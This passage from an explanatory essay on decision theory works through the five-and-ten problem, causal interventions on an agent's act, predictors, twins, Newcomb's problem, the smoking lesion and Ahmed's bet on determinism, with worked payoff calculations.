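    if a proof turns up with x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

This A favours the $5 exactly as the old one did, but it takes the $10. The stand-ins for 5 and 10 immediately return 5 and 10, so U pays 5 and 10 respectively. Of the nine possible sentences, only the one with x = 5 and y = 10 is true. A sound proof system can't prove the others, so the search never finds a proof with x > y, and the last line returns 10.

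The spurious proof fails because the new claim about the $10 has no "if" in it. The old proof used the claim "if A returns 10, U pays 0", which would be true if A returned 5, because its "if" part would be false. The new claim is about what U pays a program that always returns 10 here, and nothing A does can make that amount 0.

The post gives the example of a professor who wonders what would happen if he slashed the tyres on his own car. He would only do it for an excellent reason, but he doesn't conclude from this that it is a good idea. *A rephrasing of and footnote to an embedded agency proposal*, a follow-up by the same author, explains that the professor imagines someone just like himself who has made the choice, ignores why that person made it, and asks what happens to them.

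A commenter on the original post agreed that the method solves the five-and-ten problem, but called its counterfactual "basically a causal do() operator". The method might therefore fail on harder problems that the theory behind proof-searching agents was meant to solve, such as the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver passes two junctions that he can't tell apart. The author replied that the five-and-ten problem is perhaps the easiest decision imaginable, and that the post was only meant to provide a framework in which an agent that proves things about itself can get such decisions right.

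The commenter's description fits the plain problem, but the stand-in and the do operator can give different results. The post also considers a game in which the agent makes two choices and wins a prize only if they match. Suppose the prize is the amount it names both times. When the agent imagines naming $10 the first time, its stand-in makes the second choice using the agent's ordinary code, which takes the altered first choice into account, so it names $10 again and wins. The same happens in reverse. If the agent imagines naming $5 the second time, its stand-in names $5 the first time too, because the code for the first choice takes the altered second choice into account. A causal intervention on the second choice would leave the first unchanged.

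The difference arises because the whole universe program receives the stand-in, so any part of U that runs or reads the agent gets the altered version. Forcing a physical act, by contrast, replaces only the run that moves the arm. The follow-up post adds the assumption that programs that inspect the agent's code should not distinguish between a choice set in advance and one that the agent reaches by deliberating. The two-bill U contains no such program, so the assumption isn't needed there.

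Comments on *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* also turn that proposal into code. For each amount, the agent replaces the definition of A with the axiom that A returns that amount, then looks for a proof of what U pays. One commenter thought that this solves the problem by bringing back a "cartesian barrier", a clean separation between the decision-making process and everything else. That description is fair, at least for a single decision, because Demski and Garrabrant's U took no input and the replacement axiom gives it one.

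Researchers outside decision theory also represent interventions as edits to a program. *Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis* (Witty, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype that writes causal models as source code and interventions as programs that edit this code. Its purpose is to infer causal structure from data, and its edits can do more than set a variable to a constant, such as shift it by some amount.

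### What stays fixed

When the agent forces its act, it changes the act and whatever the act causes. It keeps the following as they are:

- its source code
- the output of that code
- every forecast that anyone makes from the code, whether by reading it or by running a copy
- any other fact that isn't an effect of the act, such as the weather or the probability of a cosmic ray

An agent that follows the causal procedure returns 10, so its two imagined situations look like this:

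| | Act forced to $5 | Act forced to $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A | A |
| Output of A | 10 | 10 |
| Forecast made by running A | $10 | $10 |
| Bill the arm picks up | $5 | $10 |
| Payoff | $5 | $10 |

The entries in the right-hand column agree with each other and describe what actually happens. In the left-hand column, the arm picks up the $5 even though the code returns 10, as might happen if a motor jammed, and the forecast is wrong. This does no harm in the plain two-bill problem, because the agent's payment doesn't depend on a forecast.

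A forecast's date doesn't affect whether it stays fixed. Suppose an inspector runs the code next week to find out which bill the agent should have taken. Her result stays at 10 in both columns because it depends on the code, not the arm. If she watches a recording of the arm instead, her report changes with the act. A comment on another forum post, *Decision theory*, gives the general rule that an agent intervening on its action has to treat the action as uncorrelated with everything in the world except the action's effects.

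If the agent keeps its code's output fixed, it doesn't have to imagine false mathematics. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes a robot that learns its source code, takes action X, and later runs the code and sees that it returns X. The robot would still like to say that it could have taken action Y. CDT lets it imagine this without contradiction by supposing that the code still returns X but the robot's body does Y.

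### Locating the act in a machine

The first step is to find the act variable, which is easy in a graph with four variables but not in a real machine. An accurate description of a computer contains transistors and currents, and no single component is "the agent's action". Someone has to draw a boundary around part of the machine and treat what happens there as the act. Soares and Fallenstein call CDT "underspecified" for this reason.

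They mention an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell that shows how a boundary can end up in the wrong place. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, was supposed to evolve a circuit that oscillates. The circuit it evolved instead used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. Anyone who had modelled only the circuit's intended connections would have missed how it produced the oscillations.

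The choice of boundary can change the answer even with two bills on a table. Suppose the processor sends a command, the motors respond, and the gripper closes on a bill. The command to take the $5 always works, but the command to take the $10 works only 40% of the time, and otherwise the agent gets nothing. If the act variable is the gripper closing on a bill, the agent compares $5 with $10 and tries to take the $10. If the variable is the command, it compares $5 with 0.4 × $10 = $4 and takes the $5. The second comparison is better because the agent controls only which command it sends, not whether the motors work.

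An agent that runs on several machines, another of Soares and Fallenstein's difficult cases, raises the question of how much the act variable should include. Suppose three machines run the same code and the arm follows the majority. If each machine treats only its own vote as the act, it holds the other two votes fixed. Those two always match because they come from the same code, so they already determine the result. Forcing the machine's own vote to 5 or to 10 makes no difference, and it has no reason to prefer the $10. If the act variable is the combined vote, the calculation gives $5 and $10 as before.

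Computation can also have side effects. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that might overheat, in an environment where some actions require more computation than others. A model that treats the action as a single unit and leaves out the transistors may be unable to represent the heat. They thought causal graphs could plausibly capture such cases, but how to do so was not yet obvious to them.

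Some of these cases can be handled by choosing an early enough act variable. Suppose the arm needs a long calculation to reach the $10, and the heat from that calculation does $6 worth of damage, so the $10 is worth only $4. Reaching the $5 takes almost no calculation. If the act variable is the closing of the gripper, the calculation is already over, so the heat is upstream and stays fixed. The agent then compares 10 − 6h with 5 − 6h, where h is the probability that the long calculation has taken place, and takes the $10 whatever h is. If the act variable is the command that starts the calculation, the heat is downstream, so the agent compares $4 with $5 and takes the $5.

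Heat from the deliberation itself is harder to deal with. An agent that has worked out the value of both bills has already generated that heat, and no command it sends can undo the damage. It could first decide how long to deliberate, but that decision also takes computation.

These examples favour placing the act variable early, but placing it too far back changes the theory. *Decision theory* describes an agent that intervenes on its "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions. If someone scans this circuitry, her conclusion is an effect of the innards but not of the arm's movement, so it can change under an intervention on the innards but stays fixed under an intervention on the arm. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, classify the main decision theories using graphs that can represent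 the rule behind a decision separately from the decision itself. In the plain five-and-ten problem, with reliable motors and no costly heat, forcing the circuitry or forcing the arm gives the same $5 and $10, because nobody scans the circuitry.

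## Testing the forced act against a predictor and a twin

Forcing the arm to each bill in turn works in the plain five-and-ten problem because only the arm affects the payment. Adding one program can make the payment depend on something else as well.

### A bonus for the code's output

The following example is invented, but it keeps the bills and the agent from Demski and Garrabrant's version. A second program runs the agent's source code on a separate computer. If the code outputs 5, the second program adds $20 to whatever the agent picks up:

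```
Bonus():
    if A() = 5, return 20
    otherwise, return 0

U():
    if the arm picks up the $5, return 5 + Bonus()
    if the arm picks up the $10, return 10 + Bonus()
```

Bonus is a predictor because it runs the agent's code and acts on the result, regardless of the arm. The agent reasons from a causal graph and never runs Bonus, so the two programs don't call each other in an endless loop.

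The arm and the code can each go either way, which gives four cases:

| | Code outputs 5 | Code outputs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm picks up the $5 | $25 | $5 |
| Arm picks up the $10 | $30 | $10 |

If the hardware works, the arm does what the code returns, so the agent ends up with either $25 or $10. The other two cases require a fault, such as a jammed motor.

The agent knows all this. In its graph, two routes now lead from the output to the payoff:

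output → physical act → payoff

output → bonus → payoff

When the agent forces its act, it cuts the arrow from the output to the act. The bonus isn't downstream of the act, so it stays as it was. Let q now be the probability the agent gives to its code outputting 5. Then

EU(do(act = 5)) = q × 25 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5 + 20q

EU(do(act = 10)) = q × 30 + (1 − q) × 10 = 10 + 20q

Taking the $10 yields $5 more than taking the $5 whatever q is, so a causal decision theorist takes the $10. Her code therefore outputs 10, and she gets no bonus and ends up with $10. A program containing only "return 5" would have ended up with $25.

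The causal agent has its facts right. It may know that its code outputs 10, in which case q is 0 and it compares $5 with $10. Both figures are correct for an arm that moves on its own, since Bonus has already found that the code outputs 10. The agent may also know that programs that output 5 get $25, but it never compares that $25 with the $10, and causal decision theorists dispute that it should.

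The agent that reasons about hard-wired stand-ins may do better here, depending on how the programmer writes the universe. If U passes the stand-in to Bonus as well, the stand-in for 5 gets $25 and the stand-in for 10 gets $10. The agent can prove both, so it returns 5 and collects the bonus. If Bonus has its own copy of A, the stand-ins don't affect the bonus. The agent then makes the same comparison as the causal agent, with the same bonus added to both payoffs, and returns 10.

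### Columns and the diagonal

The example is an instance of a general rule. Write U(a, b) for what the universe pays when the physical act is a and the code outputs b. CDT chooses the act a that maximises

Σ P(output b) × U(a, b)

where the sum runs over the possible outputs. The probabilities are the same for every act. But if the hardware works and the rest of the world responds to the same output, a program that outputs a receives

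U(a, a)

CDT compares the entries within each column of the table and averages over the columns. The amounts that working programs receive lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. When the act with the best average doesn't have the best entry on the diagonal, CDT leaves the agent with less than it could have had. In the plain problem the two columns are identical, so this can't happen.

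David Lewis's version of CDT gives the same result using hypotheses about causal dependence instead of graphs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of it, the agent weights each hypothesis by its unconditional probability, meaning its probability before she supposes that she performs any particular act. If the hypotheses are "the code outputs 5" and "the code outputs 10", Lewis's formula is the sum above.

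The payment often has two separate parts, one that depends on the act and one that depends on the output. Let d be the extra amount earned directly by the act CDT favours, and let c be the extra amount earned by outputting the other act. The part that depends on the output is the same for both forced acts, so only d affects CDT's choice. A program that outputs the favoured act gains d but misses out on c, so it does worse whenever c is greater than d. In the example, d is $5 and c is $20, so the agent is $15 worse off.

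CDT can still choose the best action when the world contains a predictor. If the bonus for outputting 5 were only $3, a program that output 5 would get $8, so taking the $10 would still be best. If the predictor paid the $20 for outputting 10 instead, the causal agent would take the $10 and get $30 in total.

The probabilities cancel only when the direct gain is the same in every column. If one act is better in one column and worse in another, CDT's advice can depend on what the agent expects to do.

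### A predictor that makes mistakes

Suppose the predictor sometimes gets the output wrong. Let r be its accuracy, the probability that it identifies the output correctly, and assume that r is the same for both outputs. On average, the two programs receive

output 5: 5 + 20r

output 10: 10 + 20(1 − r) = 30 − 20r

The program that outputs 5 does better when 40r is greater than 25, so when r is greater than 0.625.

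| Accuracy | Program that outputs 5 | Program that outputs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $15.00 | $20.00 |
| 62.5% | $17.50 | $17.50 |
| 75% | $20.00 | $15.00 |
| 90% | $23.00 | $12.00 |
| 100% | $25.00 | $10.00 |

The causal agent's comparison doesn't involve r. If s is the probability that the predictor reports a 5, the agent compares 5 + 20s with 10 + 20s, and takes the $10 whether the predictor is perfect or no better than a coin flip. As the predictor improves, the agent's average payoff falls from $20 to $10.

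A predictor could be 62.5% accurate by running the code only a quarter of the time and tossing a fair coin otherwise. It would be right in all of the first cases and half of the others (0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625). *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) uses the same construction for a version of Newcomb's problem with a 75% accurate predictor, which tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or fill the box at random.

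The same reasoning works for other amounts. Switching a program's output changes the probability of the bonus by r − (1 − r), or 2r − 1. The switch pays when (2r − 1) × c is greater than d, which means that

r > (1 + d/c) / 2

With d = 5 and c = 20, this gives 0.625 again. The predictor needn't be perfect. If the bonus is much larger than the direct gain, d/c is close to zero, so an accuracy slightly above one half is enough.

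Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, derived this threshold for Newcomb's problem. His formula averages the predictor's accuracy for agents who make the first choice and its accuracy for agents who make the second, without assuming that the two are equal.

This average can be very different from the share of forecasts that are right. Suppose 95% of programs output 5, the rest output 10, and a broken predictor always predicts 5. It is right 95% of the time. But its accuracy is 100% for programs that output 5 and 0% for programs that output 10, so Lewis's average is 50%. Every program gets the $20, so a program that outputs 10 gets $30, while one that outputs 5 gets $25. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, makes the same point about Newcomb's problem and recommends specifying the predictor's accuracy separately for each choice.

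### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the same problem with larger amounts. The $1,000 in the transparent box corresponds to the extra $5 that the arm can pick up, and the million corresponds to the bonus. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares work out the two interventions as follows:

EU(do(one box)) = 1,000,000p

EU(do(both boxes)) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

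Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of p.

How much agents receive depends on the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor is 99% accurate, agents who take one box average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Those who take both average $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. The causal agent knows how it reasons, so it should expect the box to be empty. It still takes both, because taking only an empty box would leave it with nothing instead of $1,000.

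The direct gain is a thousandth of the bonus, so the threshold accuracy is (1 + 0.001)/2, or 50.05%. At that accuracy, both choices average $500,500. A predictor that runs the code in one case out of a thousand and tosses a coin in the rest is exactly this accurate.

Many people find it hard to believe that such a weak predictor could matter. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. At that accuracy, one-boxers average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000. Neal defends two-boxing against predictors of this kind, but he thinks many people would take one box. He notes that philosophers writing about the problem often assume an accuracy of about 90%. Some also reduce the prize to 100 or even 10 times the sure amount, perhaps because another thousand dollars means less to someone who already has a million. Even with a ratio of 10, one-boxers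 average more than two-boxers once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 55%.

### Identical twins

A predictor isn't necessary, because a second copy of the agent has the same effect. Soares and Fallenstein show this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard example from game theory in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. In their version, the players are identical deterministic programs, and each knows this. They can't communicate, and each cares only about its own payoff:

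| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the twin cooperates. Neither act causes the other, so p stays fixed when the agent forces its own act:

EU(do(cooperate)) = 2p

EU(do(defect)) = 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1

The agent therefore defects. The twin runs the same calculation and also defects, so each gets 1. If their code had output "cooperate", each would have got 2. The agent's calculation relies on the cells with 3 and 0, in which the twins act differently, but identical deterministic programs facing the same situation must act the same way.

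The answer changes if someone can alter one program without altering the other. Soares and Fallenstein agree with CDT that anyone who could reprogram the agent after the copying should make it defect, because the twin would keep the old code and its choice would be independent of the change. In the example with the bills, the equivalent is to rewire the arm to take the $10 while leaving Bonus with a copy of code that outputs 5, which yields $30. They object to CDT as a rule for writing the code that both twins will run.

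The twins don't have to be identical either. Here the direct gain from defecting is 1 and the twin's cooperation is worth 2, so the threshold is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 75%. Soares and Fallenstein suggest an opponent who makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time. Against this opponent, cooperating yields 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 on average, and defecting yields 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.2. They also describe an artificial agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings well enough to predict its choice with 90% accuracy.

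*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an example with human prisoners, in which the direct gain from confessing depends on what the partner does. A prisoner who confesses serves five years instead of eight if her partner also confesses, and none instead of one if her partner stays silent. She is 80% confident that her partner will do as she does. Given that she stays silent, she expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years in prison. Given that she confesses, she expects 0.8 × 5 = 4 years. CDT still recommends confessing, because it shortens her sentence whatever her partner does.

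Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if the other leaves the $1,000. Each prisoner serves as the other's predictor, though neither has to forecast anything, and they may choose in either order or at the same time. Lewis thought the essential requirement was a process that the agent can't affect but whose result is evidence about the agent's choice.

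The most obvious way to predict what an agent will do is to make a replica of the agent and see what it does. Lewis allowed for replicas made of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus or marks on paper, and noted that even a poor replica has some predictive power. The easiest replica of a person to find is another person in the same situation. With Lewis's payoffs, leaving the thousand has the higher expected payoff, conditional on the agent's choice, if the other prisoner matches the agent more than 50.05% of the time. Lewis accepted this arithmetic and still thought it rational to take the thousand, however alike the two prisoners might be.

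### The smoking lesion

A predictor's accuracy measures how well its forecasts match agents' choices, but not why they match. A program receives U(a, a) only if the match results from the program's output. The *smoking lesion problem* is a standard example of a match with a different explanation.

Smoking causes cancer, but in the 1950s tobacco companies promoted the idea that a genetic factor caused both the desire to smoke and the disease, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts. The philosopher Brian Skyrms based a decision problem on a similar assumption. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking doesn't affect the risk. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

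If we assume for simplicity that everyone with the lesion smokes and no one else does, the numbers are the same as in Newcomb's problem. The agent expects $990,000 given that she refrains and $11,000 given that she smokes, so an evidential decision theorist refrains. A causal decision theorist keeps the probability of cancer fixed, finds that smoking is better by $1,000, and smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the causal agent can reuse its graph from Newcomb's problem here by changing the labels.

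But the causal answer has very different consequences in the two problems. An agent that takes both boxes can expect to find the opaque box empty, and would have done better with a program that output "one box". An agent who smokes loses nothing by it, because if someone changed her program so that she refrained, she would have the same arteries and risk of cancer, and would miss out on $1,000 worth of pleasure.

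The two problems differ in what lies upstream of the agent's output. The lesion comes before the output and influences it:

lesion → output → smoking

lesion → cancer

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs or analyses the agent's decision procedure, so the forecast comes after the output in the order of dependence, even though the predictor makes it before the agent acts:

output → taking the boxes

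output → forecast → contents of the opaque box

CDT treats the two cases alike because it intervenes on the last step, the physical act. The act causes neither the cancer nor the forecast, so CDT holds both fixed. This is harmless for the cancer, which would also stay fixed if the output of the agent's decision procedure changed.

Two facts have a *logical correlation* when they are correlated because they depend on the same computation, though neither causes the other. The forecast and the act are logically correlated, and so are the choices of identical twins and the answers of two calculators working on the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo that are both pink by coincidence. If the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The lesion connects the act to cancer more systematically than a coincidence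 would, but the cancer still doesn't depend on what the agent's reasoning concludes.

Yudkowsky proposed a test that a causal decision theorist can apply too. If she can bind herself to take one box before the predictor examines her, she will do so, because the commitment will cause the predictor to fill the box. She will decline a chance to bind herself not to smoke, because that commitment has no effect on whether she gets cancer.

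The smoking lesion is more useful as an illustration of this difference than as an argument against evidential decision theory. The textbook describes a standard reply, the "tickle defence". If the lesion works by causing a desire to smoke, the agent can notice how strong her desire is. Given that knowledge, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so smoking is permissible under evidential decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares add that in a population of evidential decision theorists nobody would smoke, so the correlation the agent relies on wouldn't exist. They call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

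### What a good record can hide

A predictor can also succeed by using a trait that correlates with the choice, just as one could predict smoking from the lesion. A commenter on *Decision theory* imagines a predictor that looks only at the colour of a dot on each person's forehead. A red dot has always gone with a mental dysfunction that makes people take one box, and a blue dot with taking both. This predictor has a perfect record, but nobody can change the colour of their dot by choosing differently. The commenter suspects that people who favour two-boxing tend to imagine this kind of predictor rather than one that runs a detailed simulation.

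Neal argues that a real predictor of humans could work in much the same way, by sorting people into categories, such as graduate students in philosophy, and forecasting that each person will do what most people in that category do. He thinks such a predictor, using only present-day methods, could be accurate enough for the causal and evidential answers to conflict, and that taking both boxes would then be right. By contrast, he thinks nearly perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts, and that taking one box would then be right.

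Neal also shows that the evidence in such cases can be easily lost. In a story he takes from other philosophers, a predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides, and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. As in the tickle defence, knowing the common cause removes the correlation between the choice and the contents of the box.

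Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, provides a way to measure the difference. He treats the agent's decision theory as a variable in the causal model and asks what would happen if a policy-maker could set it for a whole population, for example through education. Let Δ be the amount by which a switch from evidential to causal decision theory raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. If x is the sure amount and z is the prize, the causal agents earn more when

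Δ < x/z

and less when Δ is greater than x/z.

A predictor that uses only age, sex and education has a Δ of zero if the policy doesn't change them. Causal decision theorists then earn more, no matter how good the predictor's record is. A predictor that also uses eye movements or neural activity may respond to the agent's way of deciding, so Δ can be large. For a predictor whose accuracy r comes entirely from running the agent's code, Δ is 2r − 1, and Sjölander's condition gives the same threshold as Lewis's formula.

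Many predictors would combine both methods. Suppose the agent at the table is one of many robots with blue or red casings. Of the robots whose code outputs 5, 90% are blue, and of those whose code outputs 10, 90% are red. The predictor runs a robot's code in one case out of five and otherwise goes by the colour. Its accuracy is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 92%, far above the threshold of 62.5%.

Yet the robot does better with code that outputs 10. Changing the output to 5 affects the forecast only when the predictor runs the code, which happens one time in five. The change therefore adds 0.2 × $20 = $4 to the average bonus but loses $5 because the arm picks up the smaller bill. An evidential agent that doesn't know its own colour would expect $5 + 0.92 × $20 = $23.40 given that it takes the $5, and $10 + 0.08 × $20 = $11.60 given that it takes the $10. It would therefore take the $5 and lose $1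 on average. The causal agent takes the $10, which is the better choice here, but it would also take the $10 if the predictor ran the code every time.

To get both cases right, an agent has to estimate how much of the predictor's success depends on its own output. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent should treat exact copies of itself as fully under its control, with this control falling off sharply for agents that are merely similar, but they leave open how this would work. The estimate is easy to calculate for the robots, because the predictor either runs the code or doesn't. It is much harder when the predictor uses a rough model of the agent, or when the twin is another person who reasons in a similar way.

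## Checking whether the forced situation is possible

An agent whose code returns 10 evaluates taking the $5 by imagining its arm picking up the $5 anyway. If the hardware never fails, nothing could explain that movement, so the agent is comparing a possible situation with an impossible one.

### A perfect predictor that errs once

Yudkowsky and Soares blame CDT's losses on such "impossible interventions". They imagine a causal decision theorist, Carl, who has just taken both boxes from a perfect predictor and got $1,000. If someone asks Carl what would have happened if he had taken only the opaque box, he keeps the forecast fixed and answers that he would have left with nothing. For that to happen, a predictor that never errs would have had to err on this very decision. In their view, causal decision theorists imagine breaking too many correlations between an act and its surroundings, whereas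 evidential decision theorists can't imagine breaking any.

An imperfect predictor raises the same difficulty. Carl holds the forecast fixed while he varies his act, so the forecast is right in exactly one of his two imagined situations. If p is his probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing, the predictor is right with probability p when he forces one-boxing and 1 − p when he forces two-boxing. These two probabilities add up to 100%, but they should add up to 198% for a predictor that is right 99% of the time about each choice.

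Imagining an impossible situation doesn't always lead to bad advice. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, an agent hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and perfect predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor explains that it sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Carl would refuse because paying doesn't get rid of termites, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree with him. But if he has termites and imagines having paid, he pictures himself with the letter, the termites and $1,000 less, which the predictor's rule excludes.

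### Taylor's objection to the plain calculation

Jessica Taylor objects to CDT even when the agent is only choosing between two bills. In *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, her 2020 post about a robot that learns its own code, she assumes that if the robot could have acted differently, it does so in some possible world with the same laws of physics. In that world the robot's body still does what its code returns, so the code has to return something else, which is mathematically impossible. A causal decision theorist instead imagines a world where the code returns the same output but the body does something different, which violates the laws of physics.

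Taylor makes this criticism explicitly in the discussion of *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, a response to another of her posts. She writes that CDT solves the five-and-ten problem "by constructing physically impossible counterfactuals". The response's author had thought that the problem affected only agents that use logical implication in place of a counterfactual, but conceded that it was broader.

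To show why the impossibility might matter, Taylor imagines a demon that looks for violations of physics and destroys the universe if it finds one. It never finds one, so it shouldn't affect anyone's choices. But suppose the agent includes the demon in its causal graph. Suppose also that no ordinary fault could separate the arm from the code, and that the agent values the loss of the universe at −$1,000 (a low figure, but enough for the example):

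| | Agent is sure its code outputs 5 | Agent is sure its code outputs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Act forced to $5 | $5 | −$995 |
| Act forced to $10 | −$990 | $10 |

If an agent is sure it will take the $5, it now does so, because it expects any other arm movement to set off the demon. The evidential agent in the cosmic ray problem fails in the same way, and forcing the act was supposed to prevent that failure.

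Such a demon is far-fetched, and a designer who knew it would never act could leave it out of the graph. But a bet, which is much more ordinary, can cause a similar problem.

### A bet on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed describes the bet in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Suzie believes that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything she does, but she still regards her choices as free, at least in the sense that they are worth deliberating about. Billy offers her two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she lowers her hand now. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it.

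| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | +$1 | −$10 |

Suzie can't affect what happened 10 million years ago, so a causal decision theorist gives P the same probability, p, whichever bet she imagines taking. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, writes out the sums:

EU(do(Bet 1)) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

EU(do(Bet 2)) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

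Bet 1 is better by $9 for every value of p. But if Suzie raises her hand, the past didn't determine her to lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out before she chooses. The case involves no predictor, and Billy can take another dollar from her each time they play.

The other two cells describe things that can't happen if Suzie is right about determinism. To win $10, she would have to raise her hand even though the past and the laws required her to lower it. Ahmed therefore restates the choice as a bet on the laws of nature. If the laws hold for the next five minutes, raising her hand loses $1 and lowering it wins $1. If they fail, raising it wins $10 and lowering it loses $10. So Bet 1 amounts to a ten-to-one bet that a law of nature is about to fail, and she is certain that none will.

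Many philosophers accept CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem even when the predictor is infallible. Ahmed reports that everyone he tried the bet on, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, including the causal decision theorists, who insisted that their theory didn't really recommend Bet 1. He adds that only a strange person would believe in an infallible predictor, but plenty of sensible people believe in determinism.

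Determinism isn't essential either. Ahmed describes a version in which the laws only make a past event Q more or less likely, given what Suzie does. Suppose the probability of Q is 20% given that she takes the first bet and 80% given that she takes the second. The first bet wins $3 if Q happened and otherwise loses $1. The second wins $1 if Q happened and otherwise loses $3. Causal decision theorists prefer the first because it is $2 better whether or not Q happened. Yet people who take it lose 20 cents on average (0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1), while people who take the second gain 20 cents.

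### The same bet on source code

An agent that is a program can face this problem without holding a view about physics. In an invented version, a bookmaker offers the agent bets with Ahmed's payoffs on the proposition that its source code returns "Bet 2" in this situation. The arm places a bet by pressing one of two buttons. The bookmaker then reads the code and settles the bet.

| | Code returns "Bet 2" | Code returns "Bet 1" |
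|---|---|---|
| Arm places Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Arm places Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

The arm's movement doesn't affect the code, so the calculation is the same as Suzie's and the causal agent takes Bet 1. Its code therefore returns "Bet 1", and it loses $1. A program that only returns "Bet 2" would win $1.

Knowing its own code doesn't help the agent. If it has worked out that its code returns "Bet 1", it compares −$1 with −$10 in the right-hand column. It chooses to lose $1 because it thinks the alternative is losing $10, although no working copy of any program could lose $10.

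This is the columns-and-diagonal pattern from the bonus example. Bet 1 is $9 better within each column, but an agent whose code returns "Bet 2" is in a column that is $11 better. The causal agent takes Bet 1, so it ends up $2 worse off.

The causal agent can lose money even when the forced situation is possible. Suppose a fault makes the arm press the wrong button one time in a hundred, so that all four cells can happen. A program that returns "Bet 1" averages 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −$1.09, and one that returns "Bet 2" averages +$1.09. The causal agent still takes Bet 1. When it forces Bet 1, it weights the $10 prize by the probability it assigns to the code returning "Bet 2", which might be 50% before it has finished deliberating. But a program can win that prize only through a fault, which happens 1% of the time.

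In the plain five-and-ten problem, the forced situation is just as impossible, but the impossibility does no harm because no money depends on what the code returns.

### Changing the past, the laws or neither

The wider difficulty, which predates computers, is that if the past and the laws of nature together determine what someone does, they can't both stay the same while she does something else. Wolfgang Schwarz observes in *Decision-making under determinism*, a 2014 blog post, that a causal decision theorist would like to hold both fixed because the agent controls neither, but the two together logically settle her choice. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, list the options, following the philosopher Daniel Nolan: supposing a different past, supposing different laws, or giving up the idea that doing otherwise was possible.

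Ordinary questions about machines leave the same thing open. The blog post *Causal Decision Theory Violates Physics* imagines a deterministic robot that shoots someone, and asks what would have been different if it hadn't. A car might have hit the robot, its finger might have stuck, or its programming might have been different. The post concludes that a causal decision theorist has to imagine a contradiction, a world with the same physical laws in which a robot disobeys them.

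David Lewis's account avoids the contradiction. To evaluate "if she had done this", he looks at the possible worlds most similar to ours in which she does it. These worlds match ours until shortly before the act. Then a "small miracle" occurs, an inconspicuous event that breaks one of our laws of nature, and from then on everything follows our laws again. In Ahmed's example, Nixon doesn't press the button on his washing machine. In the nearest worlds where he does, history is the same until a neuron fires in his brain that didn't actually fire. That firing breaks our laws but not the slightly different laws of the world it happens in, so the description is consistent.

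Lewis's account keeps the distant past fixed, so P has the same truth value whichever way Suzie imagines moving her hand, and she takes Bet 1. The account also causes a problem in another of Ahmed's cases. A scientist is almost certain that a deterministic system of laws, L, is true. She must endorse L or deny it, and cares only about being right. Suppose L is true and she endorses it. She is right, but if she had denied it, a small miracle would have occurred and L would have been false, so she would have been right then too. Now suppose L is true and she denies it. She is wrong, but if she had endorsed it, the miracle would have made L false and she would still have been wrong. If L is false, denying it does at least as well as endorsing it. Denying L is therefore never the worse option, and CDT permits her to deny a theory she firmly believes.

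Cian Dorr and Jeremy Goodman instead hold that if Suzie had moved her hand differently, the laws would have been the same and the past would have differed all the way back, perhaps only in the exact arrangement of some atoms. Schwarz notes in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that combining this view with CDT gives the answers Ahmed wants. If Suzie had lowered her hand, P would have been true, so she expects to win $1.

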